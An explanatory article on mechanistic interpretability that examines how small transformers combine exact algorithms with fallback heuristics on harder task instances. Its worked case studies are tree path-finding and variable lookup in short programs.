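# Switching from a clean algorithm to fallback heuristics on hard task instances

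## Circuits, difficulty and what counts as a change of method

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. For some narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or looking up a name in a list, researchers have described a network's procedure closely enough to predict many of its answers. They usually work out these descriptions using inputs that the network handles well. For several networks, the description seems to hold only partly on harder inputs of the same task.

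*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a small network trained to find paths through branching diagrams. The input lists the connections and names a starting point and a goal, and the network has to output the route between them. When the goal is at most five steps away, the network finds the next step by exact search, working backwards from the goal. On longer routes, it has too few layers to complete that search, so it also uses partial routes stored elsewhere in the input and a rule of thumb that favours neighbouring points that are not dead ends. Some of its moves on these routes are therefore partly guesses. The network still gets 99.7% of unseen diagrams right, so little of this is visible from its outputs.

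Each diagram is an *instance* of the task, and route length is the task's *difficulty variable*, the measurable property that makes instances harder. The backward search is a *clean algorithm*, a method that can be stated step by step and gives the right answer for every instance within its range. The rule about dead ends is a *heuristic*, which takes little computation and is often right. A *fallback* is any method whose causal influence on the answer grows on instances where another method no longer suffices.

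### What researchers can measure inside a transformer

The path-finding network is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols) and turns each into a list of numbers. Each list starts a running total at its token's position, called the residual stream, which a stack of layers reads from and adds to in turn. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the state at any layer as the sum of the initial list and everything the layers so far have added. The additions come from attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the network converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every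 token that could come next.

The number of layers is fixed, so a procedure that needs one layer per step can take at most that many steps before the model produces the next token. Harder instances can require more steps than this.

Suppose the prompt reads "Mia has the lamp, Omar has the drum, Lena has the kite. Who has the kite?" A network that answers correctly gives "Lena" a higher logit than "Omar". The difference between these two logits, called the logit difference, is a common measure of how strongly the network's output favours the right answer.

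To find out where the answer comes from, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal activity, such as which of the three clauses the question is about. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that later layers use it. Ablation tests a component's effect on the output by removing its contribution, or by replacing it with an average or with its value on another input. Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, copies a component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If activity from a prompt about the drum changes the answer from "Lena" to "Omar", that activity carried information that determines the answer.

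### How a circuit is found and scored

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces the network's behaviour on a task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure. For each instance in a dataset, researchers score how much the output depends on each connection, either by ablating the connection or by using gradients to estimate the effect more quickly. They average the scores over the dataset and rank the connections. Then they keep the smallest top-ranked set that preserves enough of the behaviour, generally at least 80%, on instances held back for testing.

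"Enough of the behaviour" is the circuit's *faithfulness*:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a contrasting prompt. G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which all activity comes from the contrasting prompt. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit −2 and the circuit 2, then f = (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. f can also be above 1 or below 0. With the same full model and empty circuit, a circuit that scores 3.5, better than the full model, has an f of 1.1, and one that scores −2.5 has an f of −0.1.

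This ratio is less stable on hard instances if the full model barely prefers the right answer there. With m(G) = 0.3 and m(∅) = −0.2, for example, the denominator shrinks from 5 to 0.5, so a change of 0.2 in m(C) moves f by 0.4 instead of 0.04. Barez and colleagues warn about ratios of this form for the same reason. A circuit found on easy instances can therefore look much worse, or much better, on hard ones without any change in what the network computes.

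Averaging causes a different problem, because it can hide connections that matter only on hard instances. In a dataset of 90 easy instances and 10 hard ones, a connection that scores 1.0 on every hard instance and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, and ranks below a connection that scores 0.2 everywhere. Real datasets often have fewer hard examples than easy ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports this imbalance in its datasets and attributes it to the difficulty of collecting hard examples.

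A single circuit can contain two methods, even when it is found on a balanced dataset, so a single faithful circuit is no evidence for a single method. Rai and colleagues mixed sums and list look-ups in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. That circuit scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on look-ups. But the circuit found from sums alone scored −0.17 on look-ups, and the circuit found from look-ups alone scored 0.12 on sums.

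### Four explanations of the same drop

Suppose a network's accuracy falls as instances get harder, or a circuit found on easy instances stops accounting for the network's output. Call the method found on easy instances A. At least four explanations are possible.

In a *hand-off*, the simplest case to picture, method A determines the answer up to some value of the difficulty variable, the *switch point*, and method B determines it beyond that. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an exact way to state the claim that a network does this. They write each candidate method as a causal model, a small set of intermediate quantities with rules for computing them, and assign each input to one of the models. They then use interchange interventions to test each model on the inputs assigned to it. The score is the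 proportion of interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output.

They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they had fine-tuned to add three numbers and to evaluate short logical expressions. In one comparison on the logic task, single causal models accounted for at most half of the 64 possible inputs without error, while a combination accounted for 75%. This is evidence that one description does not fit every input, but it is weaker evidence that the model switches methods as inputs get harder. Their algorithm assigns each input to whichever causal model fits, so a combination can hardly do worse than its parts, and the resulting groups need not follow difficulty. They do describe a network that changes its order of addition with the size of the first number, but as an illustration of the definition. To make a convincing case, a study would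 need to fix the switch point first and then test new instances on both sides of it.

In a *blend*, A and B act on the same instance and only their weights change with difficulty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a blend when language models recall pairs from a list. Blends are hard to detect because both methods normally give the same answer, so the test uses a pair of prompts that makes them give different answers. For example, we can run the earlier question about Lena's kite and patch in activity from a prompt that begins "Ed has the drum, Mia has the lamp" and asks who has the drum. If that activity encodes "first clause", the patched run should answer "Mia", who comes first in the original list. If it encodes "drum", the run should answer "Omar", who has the drum there. "Ed" would mean that the patch copied a finished answer, and "Lena" would mean that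 it had no effect.

Percentages over many such runs are not quite enough, because a result of 40% "Mia" and 60% "Omar" could come from the model blending two methods on every instance, or from it using one method on some instances and the other on the rest. The logits of individual runs help distinguish these cases, since a blend should raise both names at once.

Another possibility is that the network applies *one unchanged rule* throughout, with no second method, and the rule gives wrong answers on hard instances. For example, an adding procedure that checks for a carry only from the neighbouring column gets most sums right but fails when a carry runs through several columns. The errors are telling evidence of this, because someone who knows the rule can predict the particular wrong answers.

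A correct procedure can also fail more often on long instances because each step carries some risk of error. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, and no error gets repaired, then t steps succeed with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, ten steps succeed about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a task designed to isolate this effect. The prompt supplied a dictionary of words with numbers attached. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free runs fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would still have been 86% after 15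 turns.

So the simple formula overestimated accuracy, because accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns and showed that past mistakes make new ones more likely, on top of the decline that comes with length alone. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for AI agents, treats independent errors as a useful null model, not an established law, and that seems the right use here too. If accuracy drops as p^t predicts, there is no reason to suspect a change of method. A steeper drop is a reason to look inside the network, but it doesn't show whether the old procedure has become noisier or the network has started using a new one.

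Finally, B may be a *replacement that appears only after ablation*. Networks often have redundant pathways, and when researchers ablate one attention head, another (a *backup head*) may contribute more than before. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance after a removal therefore does not show that the removed part was unused. An ablated network is in a different state from an intact network on a hard instance, so calling the backup a fallback for hard inputs requires evidence that B contributes more on hard instances in the intact network.

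The four explanations predict different results from the same ablations, at least in their pure forms:

| Explanation | Ablate A, easy instances | Ablate A, hard instances | Ablate B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | Answers break | Little changes | Little changes on easy instances; answers break on hard ones |
| Blend with shifting weights | Large loss | Smaller loss | Small loss on easy instances, larger on hard ones |
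| One unchanged rule | Answers break | Outputs change, wrong ones included | There is no B to ablate |
| Replacement after ablation | Partial loss, as B makes up the rest | Much the same | Little changes unless A is gone too |

Real networks can combine these. For example, a hand-off in a network with backup heads would produce weaker effects in every column than the table shows.

### What else changes when instances get harder

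All of this assumes that instances can be sorted by difficulty, which is harder than it sounds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* used several measures, including question length and the number of reasoning steps. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared such measures with how difficult the questions are for language models. They estimated that difficulty by fitting a formula from educational testing to the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks. The formula gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and models the probability of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β)). The number of reasoning steps correlated with β at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

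For studying methods, β is not a better difficulty variable than route length or the number of carries. β is defined by failure, so sorting by it guarantees that the hard instances are the ones models get wrong, without indicating why. Route length and the number of carries predict failure less precisely, but researchers can read them off the input and connect them to steps in a procedure.

Changing even a well-chosen variable also changes other properties of the task. For example, a list with more pairs is also a longer text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues controlled for this by padding shorter lists with filler sentences until they matched the length of a twenty-pair list. The pattern of mechanisms barely changed, so the number of pairs mattered much more than the amount of text. Other confounds are less obvious. In the diagrams that Brinkmann and colleagues generated, long routes have fewer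 branches, so a guess between neighbours is more likely to succeed on the same routes where the exact search fails.

Harder instances also tend to be rarer, and rarity alone lowers accuracy. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would do worse on improbable answers even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested this on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the decoding rule is the same for every message. Accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. A comparison of short and long sums could pick up the same effect if it ignores how common the answers are, so the answers in the easy and hard sets should be similarly common where possible.

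Wrong answers can also distort the comparison between circuits. If a network gets 95% of easy instances right and 60% of hard ones, a circuit averaged over the hard set mixes solving with failing, and its difference from the easy circuit may come entirely from the failures. Comparing only correct answers removes that problem but introduces a milder one, because the remaining hard instances may be those the network guessed correctly. It is safer to analyse right and wrong answers separately at each difficulty level and report both.

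## Finding a path in a tree: backward search that runs out of layers

The path-finding network from the previous section is the most direct example of an exact method reaching its limit. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on binary trees, in which every point (or node) has at most two children and every node except the root has exactly one parent. A node without children is a leaf. Each tree had 16 nodes and therefore 15 parent–child links, called edges. The prompt lists each edge with the parent first. The route always runs from the root to a leaf, which is the goal.

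The network is tiny, with six layers of one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It learned from 150,000 random trees, and its 99.7% score comes from 15,000 trees that were not in the training set.

Going down a tree is harder than going up, because at a node with two children, neither edge indicates which child leads to the goal. Every node has only one parent, so a search that starts at the goal and climbs never faces a choice. Climbing is still difficult for the network because it has to finish within one pass through its layers, before it outputs its first node.

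The tree below is made up, but it has the right size. A is the root.

```
A ─┬─ B ─┬─ D
   │     └─ E ── F
   └─ C ─┬─ M
         └─ G ── H ─┬─ N ── O ── P
                    └─ I ── J ── K ── L
```

### Climbing from the goal

Suppose the goal is F, three edges from the root. In layer 1, the attention head copies the parent into the position of each child's token, so that one position holds the whole edge. The same head also copies F into the last position of the prompt, where the network will produce its answer.

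In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge whose child is F and copies its parent, E. In the same way, layer 3 finds E's parent, B, and layer 4 finds B's parent, A, which is the starting point. The last position now holds the route F, E, B, A, and the network outputs B. It then runs again with B added to the prompt, outputs E, and runs once more to output F.

Brinkmann and colleagues call heads that do this *deduction heads*. They do the reverse of induction heads, a well-known type of head in language models. After an earlier "A B", an induction head predicts B when A appears again, while a deduction head returns A when B appears again. The first layer only joins edges and copies the goal, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, which is five here.

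Probes support the account of the first layer. Their results are F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. A probe on the child tokens identified the full edge with a score of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. On the parent tokens, the score reached only 0.19, because the parent comes before the child and a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. At the positions where the network produces the path, the score of a probe for the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

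For the climbing itself there is causal evidence, from a method called *causal scrubbing*. If the head in layer 3 only writes down the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for each head and calculated how much of the network's performance remained:

score = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

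L stands for loss, a measure of prediction error, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. A score of 1 means the swap did no harm, and 0 means the network did no better than uniform guessing. For paths of up to five edges, the scores were close to 1. This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because a swap would also have destroyed anything else the head contributed about the original tree.

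### What the network adds on longer paths

If the goal is L, it is seven edges from the root, A. Five steps up from L reach K, J, I, H and then G, which is still two edges below A. This partial path doesn't show whether the first step from A should be to B or C.

The network gets around this mainly by running more backward searches in parallel. It runs them at *register tokens*, which are positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas or parent tokens that it has already copied elsewhere. In layer 1, each register token receives a node from the list, and the deduction heads then climb from that node as they would from the goal. For example, by the end of layer 4, a register token that starts from I can hold I, H, G and C, while the last position holds L, K, J and I. The two subpaths share I, so the remaining layers can join them into a route that contains C. Brinkmann and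 colleagues call this *path merging*.

The starting nodes seem fairly arbitrary. For example, the token at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the list. The goal comes after all the edges in the prompt, so the register tokens select starting nodes without information about the goal and can't be responding to a long path. The network also builds subpaths on easy trees, where it doesn't need them. Because the selection doesn't depend on the goal, some hard trees may lack a subpath that fits.

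The other addition is the heuristic, a *one-step lookahead* that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. It comes from the heads in layers 5 and 6. These attend to the child token of every edge except the edges that start at the current node, and they have three effects on the logits:

1. Each edge lowers the logit of its child.
2. Each edge raises the logit of its parent.
3. Each node already on the path lowers its own logit.

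Suppose the network has moved from A to C and still has six edges to go. The heads skip the edges from C to M and from C to G. If each effect had a size of 1, the logits would change as follows:

| Node | Lowered as a child | Raised as a parent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (child of C, not a leaf) | No, edge skipped | Once | +1 |
| M (child of C, leaf) | No, edge skipped | No | 0 |
| J (elsewhere, one child) | Once | Once | 0 |
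| D (elsewhere, leaf) | Once | No | −1 |

G scores higher than M, which is correct because M is a dead end. But this count is too simple. H has two children, so it would also end up at +1, even though it is not a legal move from C. Brinkmann and colleagues say only that the effects roughly cancel for nodes elsewhere in the tree, so either the real effect sizes must differ or another part of the network must suppress nodes like H.

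At the root, the lookahead doesn't help in this example because B and C both have children. It also fails at the root of one of the real trees that Brinkmann and colleagues display. That root has two children, and each begins a chain without branches. One chain reaches the goal nine edges from the root, and the other ends after six. Every move after the first is forced, so the only real choice comes when the goal is farthest away, and neither five climbs nor the lookahead can settle it.

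Difficulty also changes within a single answer. Once the network has reached H in the made-up tree, the goal, L, is four edges away. Both of H's children have children of their own, but the backward search from L now reaches H through I, so the next node must be I. Difficulty therefore depends on the remaining distance, and a long answer gets easier as the network writes it.

### How strong the evidence for a change is

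On paths longer than five edges, causal scrubbing showed that the heads in the first four layers still behaved largely as the backward-search account predicts, but the heads in layers 5 and 6 did not. Swapping the outputs of those two heads made the network confidently wrong. These heads can make the fourth and fifth climbs on short paths, but on long ones they do other work, apparently merging and lookahead. A list of the circuit's heads would be the same in both cases, so someone who scrubbed only short paths would get a nearly perfect score for a description that fails on long ones.

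It is less clear what switches the two heads from one job to the other. Their role already varies among short paths. When the root is four edges from the goal, the head in layer 6 does not climb further. Brinkmann and colleagues say that the network detects this situation, but they do not trace the signal that carries the information.

The best evidence for a fallback comes from the register tokens. Brinkmann and colleagues chose trees with long paths and real choices between children. After layer 4, they replaced the activity at the register tokens with activity from another tree of the same kind, in ten runs of 1,000 samples each. The replacement had no effect on the logit difference when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a substantial effect beyond five. So the causal influence of the extra subpaths grows just where the main search stops being sufficient,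 and that point follows from the number of layers without being fitted to the results.

A probe also recovered the subpaths from the register tokens, with an F1 score of 0.93. This is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers used the network's attention patterns to work out which subpath each token should contain. The probe shows that the tokens' content agrees with those patterns, and the patching shows that the content matters.

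The case for the lookahead is weaker. A probe for the children of the current node scored 0.00 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. A probe for whether those children are leaves scored 0.50 after layer 5 and 0.96 after layer 6. The three logit effects come from inspecting the weights of the two heads and their contributions on an example. Patching the register tokens did not account for everything on long paths, so the lookahead may matter there. But no experiment removed the lookahead alone and measured the damage at each distance. The rule is almost certainly present in the network and would be useful on long paths, but how much it contributes there is unknown.

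On a long path, the network still climbs from the goal, at least through layer 4, and the partial route it finds becomes one end of the merged route. The extra methods add to this backward search rather than replace it. Only the last two heads change roles in a way that resembles a switch from one method to another.

The heuristic also benefits from the small size of the trees. A path of n edges uses n + 1 of the 16 nodes, which leaves 15 − n for side branches. That is six nodes for a nine-edge path and none for a 15-edge path, where no node has more than one child and the network can't take a wrong turn. The high accuracy on long paths is therefore only partly a sign of good search.

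Brinkmann and colleagues shuffled the edges during training, but their analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary checks suggested that the network handles other orders with similar mechanisms but different register tokens. The network also had only one head per layer, which probably made it easier to interpret than most.

### A replication on the same data

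In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) repeated the experiment with the original code and dataset and found three issues. One was that the code scored individual tokens, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues describe their 99.7% as the share of complete paths that were correct. Another was that the original prompt unnecessarily used separate tokens for a node as a parent and as a child.

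The third was a bias in how the code generated trees. It built the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order, so any parent off that path had a lower number than its children. A child with a lower number than its parent was therefore a sign that the parent was on the path to the goal. A network could learn to use this clue without following any edges.

Maltoni and Ferrara fixed all three issues and still got 99.9% of complete paths right. They say the bias does not invalidate the original findings, which their own experiments confirmed. Their discussion covers the backward search, the register tokens and the merging of subpaths, but not the lookahead, so the evidence for the lookahead still comes from the original study. They note that nobody has fully worked out how the merging happens.

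The bias had a large effect in a variant of the task, in which Maltoni and Ferrara removed one edge from each tree and trained a network to answer only whether the goal was still reachable. The network reached 80–90% accuracy on biased trees but only 50–60%, close to chance, on trees without the bias, so most of its apparent skill came from the clue in the numbering. Training on complete paths seems to have kept their original network from relying on this clue, perhaps because complete paths offer easy sub-problems to start from. That network first learned to predict the nodes close to the goal and to solve the shortest trees.

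Their training records also show that path length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. After two rounds of training, the network did worst on medium-length paths and better on the longest ones. Maltoni and Ferrara think this is because trees with medium-length paths are more balanced and have more two-way choices.

### Whether depth has to be the limit

The limit of L − 1 edges applies to a search that climbs one edge per layer. A network could in principle cover longer paths by joining routes it has already found. If it represents, for each node, which nodes lie within two edges, one joining step extends this range to four edges, and another extends it to eight. Starting from single edges, four doublings would cover any path in a 16-node tree.

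*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained six-layer transformers to predict the next node on a path to a goal in directed graphs, where a node may have several parents. The training examples were designed so that simple heuristics would not work. The paper then altered individual attention weights and parts of the input to reconstruct which steps mattered for each answer. For almost all examples, the reconstruction showed the network merging the nodes' sets of reachable nodes in parallel, so that the sets could double in size at each layer. The paper does not rule out that the network also uses other methods on some examples.

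Brinkmann and colleagues' network looks like a halfway case, climbing one edge at a time in the early layers and doing some merging at the end. Its reliance on a heuristic shows that training settled on a combination good enough for these trees, not that six layers were too few for exact search.

Networks that do learn to merge also have limits. One trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Many of its merges joined smaller sets than the ones available, and nothing in its training favoured larger merges. With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. In a separate test on graphs of fixed size, adding parameters did not reliably help.

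Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved how much depth can help when the weights are set by hand. Their construction outputs its moves one at a time and can backtrack. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check exactly whether a child of the current node leads to the goal within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) edges. That is nine edges with six layers, compared with five for the learned network's main search, and 17 with seven layers. If no child passes the check, the construction moves to the first unvisited child, or back to the parent if there is none.

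This is a fallback by design, but a much safer one than the lookahead. A wrong move only adds steps, because the search can go back and try another branch. Brinkmann and colleagues' network has to output a correct path the first time, so a wrong turn makes the answer wrong. The proof shows that suitable weights exist for every depth. The proof that training finds such a search covers only the two-layer version, without the long-range check. Ma and Sojoudi also point out that trees require little real search, since at most one route connects any two nodes.

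Large language models have a depth limit too when they have to answer at once. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured it with star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The goal is at the end of one branch, and the model has to name the first node on that branch. All the first nodes look alike and none is a dead end, so a one-step lookahead would do no better than chance. Each model trained on a single branch length:

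- A small transformer with eight layers, trained from scratch, learned to search up to three steps and failed at four. More layers or heads did not help.
- GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after further training on the task, reached five steps.
- GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and only worked examples in the prompt, reached seven.

Surprisingly, models with eight layers managed only three steps here, while models with six layers managed five climbs in trees. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A mixture of short and long paths allows a network to learn one step and then repeat it, which is also the order that Maltoni and Ferrara observed. When all the paths have the same length, the network gets no credit until it can do the whole search. Both the small transformer and the language models began by learning a heuristic, naming any neighbour of the central node. When the branches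 were too long, the models never got beyond chance in training. Yet models that had learned on shorter branches could handle up to eight steps, which no model learned to do when trained on that length directly. The number of layers is therefore only one limit on search in practice.

When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on longer branches than it had trained on, 95% of its errors named a wrong node on the correct branch. A backward search that stopped early and output the node it had reached would produce such errors. The model therefore seems to have kept using the same rule on hard instances, where it failed, rather than switching to a fallback. However, this evidence comes from the models' outputs, and such errors made up a smaller share in more capable models, which Xu and colleagues suspect learned several strategies at once.

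### Writing the route down

All these limits apply when the network must finish its search before writing the first word of the answer. If it can first write the route from the goal back to the root, each new token requires only one step up the tree. In Maltoni and Ferrara's experiments, a two-layer network reached 99.7% accuracy after two rounds of training when it wrote the path from leaf to root, but only 54% after 50 rounds when it wrote the same path from root to leaf.

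*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a single layer can learn the task this way. The network receives each edge with its parent and child already joined, so it does not need the first layer of Brinkmann and colleagues' network. One attention head is enough to find the path from goal to root. It matches the current node to the edge where that node is the child, then copies the parent. As training sharpens this match, the output approaches the correct path, even on unseen trees.

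To give the path from root to goal, the network first writes the route backward from the goal, then reverses it. One head finds the next node, and a second tracks the stage and starts the reversal once the route reaches the root. The network changes procedure mid-answer on every tree, whether the path is short or long, so the change is not a fallback. A longer path requires more tokens but no additional layers.

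Language models benefit in the same way. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the backward search solved star graphs with twenty steps after only 20 training updates. None of the models they had trained to answer immediately had learned to search six steps.

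## Looking up variables in short programs: a shortcut overridden when it fails

The path-finding network starts with an exact search and adds a heuristic where that search runs out of layers. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a network that does the reverse. By default, it predicts the answer from where answers usually appear in the input, and a general method takes over when that prediction would be wrong.

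The inputs are programs of 17 lines. Each of the first 16 lines assigns a digit or an earlier variable to a letter, and the last line asks for the value of one variable. Here is a made-up example without its last line:

```
 1  k = 4      5  t = b      9  p = v     13  g = 9
 2  r = k      6  c = m     10  s = h     14  w = s
 3  b = 7      7  h = 2     11  d = r     15  e = d
 4  m = r      8  v = t     12  n = t     16  j = w
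```

If the last line is "#m:", the right output is 4, because m = r, r = k and k = 4. Each assignment is a hop, so this query takes three hops. The query "#v:" also takes three, through t and b to 7. The training programs are split equally among queries with one, two, three and four hops. Every line outside the queried chain is a distractor. Some distractors branch off from the chain, as c does from m, and others are unconnected to it, like the chain from h to j.

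Wu and colleagues generated programs in which each line had a 30% chance of containing a digit and otherwise referred to an earlier variable. Line 1 had no earlier variable, so it always contained a digit. The probability of extending a chain was proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. This rule was meant to produce several long chains, because in simpler programs models had been able to pick the value of the longest chain without following any references. But chains that started on line 1 had the most time to grow, so the digit on line 1 became a good guess.

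### From guessing digits to following chains

The network resembles GPT-2, with 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer, and 37.8 million parameters. In the first 800 steps of training, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% of programs right. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there until about step 14,000. During that time, the network mostly output the digit on line 1 or line 2. It got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% when it was on line 2. It also did better on long chains than on single hops, because long chains usually start near the top of the program.

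After the plateau, accuracy rose again and ended above 99.9%, regardless of where the answer appeared or how many hops it took to reach. Five more training runs with different random starting weights went through the same three stages, but Wu and colleagues examined the internals of only one network.

### Two routes to the output

To find out how the fully trained network gets its answers, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the end of the queried chain. They then patched the network's activity on the changed program into its run on the original, one position and layer at a time, to see which patches switched the output to the new digit.

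With the query "#v:", the answer starts as the 7 on line 3 and moves along the chain to the b on line 5, the t on line 8, and then the v in the query. Head 6.5 (the fifth head in layer 6) makes most of the first move, with some help from head 7.7. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 make most of the next two. Three heads in layer 11 then copy the digit to the colon at the end of the query, where the network produces its output. Head 8.3 contributes to more than one move, so the network seems to reuse an operation across moves.

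With "#m:", the answer is the 4 on line 1, and the network copies it straight to the colon at layer 1. It does this for chains of two, three and four hops, so the answer's route depends on whether the chain starts on line 1, not on the number of hops.

Wu and colleagues found 10 directions in the residual stream that encode digits and 26 that encode variable names. Swapping only these directions between programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases for digits and 87% for names. However, probes recovered the full list of variables and their values only 9% of the time, even in the best layer. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only what the query needs. But the probes read the activity at the ends of lines, while the patching found the digits on the right-hand sides of the assignments, so the probes may have missed information stored there.

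### Whether the general method steps in "only when needed"

Wu and colleagues conclude that the general method builds on the line-1 shortcut and overrides it "only when needed". This raises the question of how the network could detect that an override is needed.

The network may not have to detect that the shortcut is about to fail. At layer 1, it has not yet followed any references, so the copying can't depend on where the chain leads. The network probably copies the digit on line 1 to the colon in every program. With "#v:", the 7 would then arrive in layer 11 and raise its own logit above that of the 4.

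The patching experiments can't confirm this, because they change only the digit at the end of the queried chain. When the query is "#v:", line 1 reads k = 4 in both runs, so the experiments wouldn't detect a copy of the 4 at the colon. A direct test would change line 1 instead and check whether the new digit's logit rises while the output stays at 7.

Results on programs of lengths not used in training count more strongly against "only when needed". Wu and colleagues tested the network on programs with 2 to 25 lines of assignments. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply below 14 lines and above 17. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortcut that fits only the training length. The layout of the programs may explain why. Each line has four tokens, so in training the digit on line 1 was always exactly 64 tokens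 before the colon. In a program with 20 assignments, the token 64 places back is on line 5.

So in a ten-line program with the answer on line 1, the shortcut fails and the general method doesn't reliably compensate, although it works in the same program for chains that start later. Perhaps the general method never fully learned to follow chains from line 1. By the time it developed, the network already got most of those programs right, so they contributed little to the error that training reduces. Or the general method may find the digit but be outweighed by the shortcut's wrong output. The shortcut does little harm in short programs when the answer is on a later line, so this second explanation would require the general method's signal to be weaker for chains from line 1. Ablating the shortcut in short programs would help to separate the two explanations.

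The two methods therefore look more like a division of labour, tuned by training for programs with 16 assignments. The general method handles chains that start after line 1, and the digit on line 1 is the default answer.

Versions of the network saved during training suggest that only one of the two shortcuts survived. Once the shortcut for answers on line 1 had formed, patching the colon position at layer 2 changed those answers over 80% of the time from then on. For answers on line 2, this worked only early in training, and later the digit travelled along the chain. Wu and colleagues say that the final solution builds on the early heuristics rather than replacing them, but this fits line 1 much better than line 2. The difference may arise because line 1 always contains a digit, while line 2 usually contains a reference.

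### Results that fit less neatly

When the query directly names the variable on line 1, as in "#k:", the evidence is split between the two routes. The results are averages over many programs, so they don't show whether the two routes are blended within individual programs.

On four-hop chains that start later, patching can follow the digit only part of the way. For "#p:", it would track the 7 as far as the b on line 5 but not to the later steps of the chain. The network still answers such programs correctly. The digit may be spread over several positions, so that replacing one is not enough, or it may pass through positions outside the chain.

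The network also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 hops, provided the answer wasn't on line 1 or 2. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of a systematic method, because training never went beyond four hops. But the moves they traced happen mainly in layers 6 to 9, too few for 13 hops at one hop per layer. The network might have found some of the answers by elimination. If the test programs kept 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain that starts on line 3 or later leaves at most one other line after line 2, so the answer would usually be the only digit in that part of the program. Chains of six or eight hops leave more distractors, so success on those is better evidence of a systematic method.

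### When early shortcuts survive training

Wu and colleagues contrast their network with the usual account of *grokking*, in which a network first fits its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. In Barez and colleagues' summary of that account, a general circuit grows gradually alongside a memorising one, whose components disappear once the general circuit is complete. One explanation is that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the more efficient circuit.

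The variable network is only a partial counterexample. Its shortcut works on new programs, so it is not memorised. Wu and colleagues also used very weak weight decay, so there was little pressure to remove the shortcut. If the general method can't handle chains from line 1, removing the shortcut would have made the network worse.

In other networks, a general method depends more directly on the early shortcut. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A simple heuristic is to answer yes when the sentences share most of their words. This fails on pairs such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". BERT learned to reject such pairs only later in training.

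Bhaskar and colleagues then pruned the network in many ways while preserving as much of its behaviour as possible. Nine attention heads survived every time, even in versions that could no longer reject swapped pairs. Four of them attend to words that occur in both sentences. Ablating three of the nine in the full network lowered accuracy only from 83.3% to 80.4% on ordinary pairs but from 86.7% to 3.6% on swapped pairs, so the heads that correct the heuristic evidently depend on its output.

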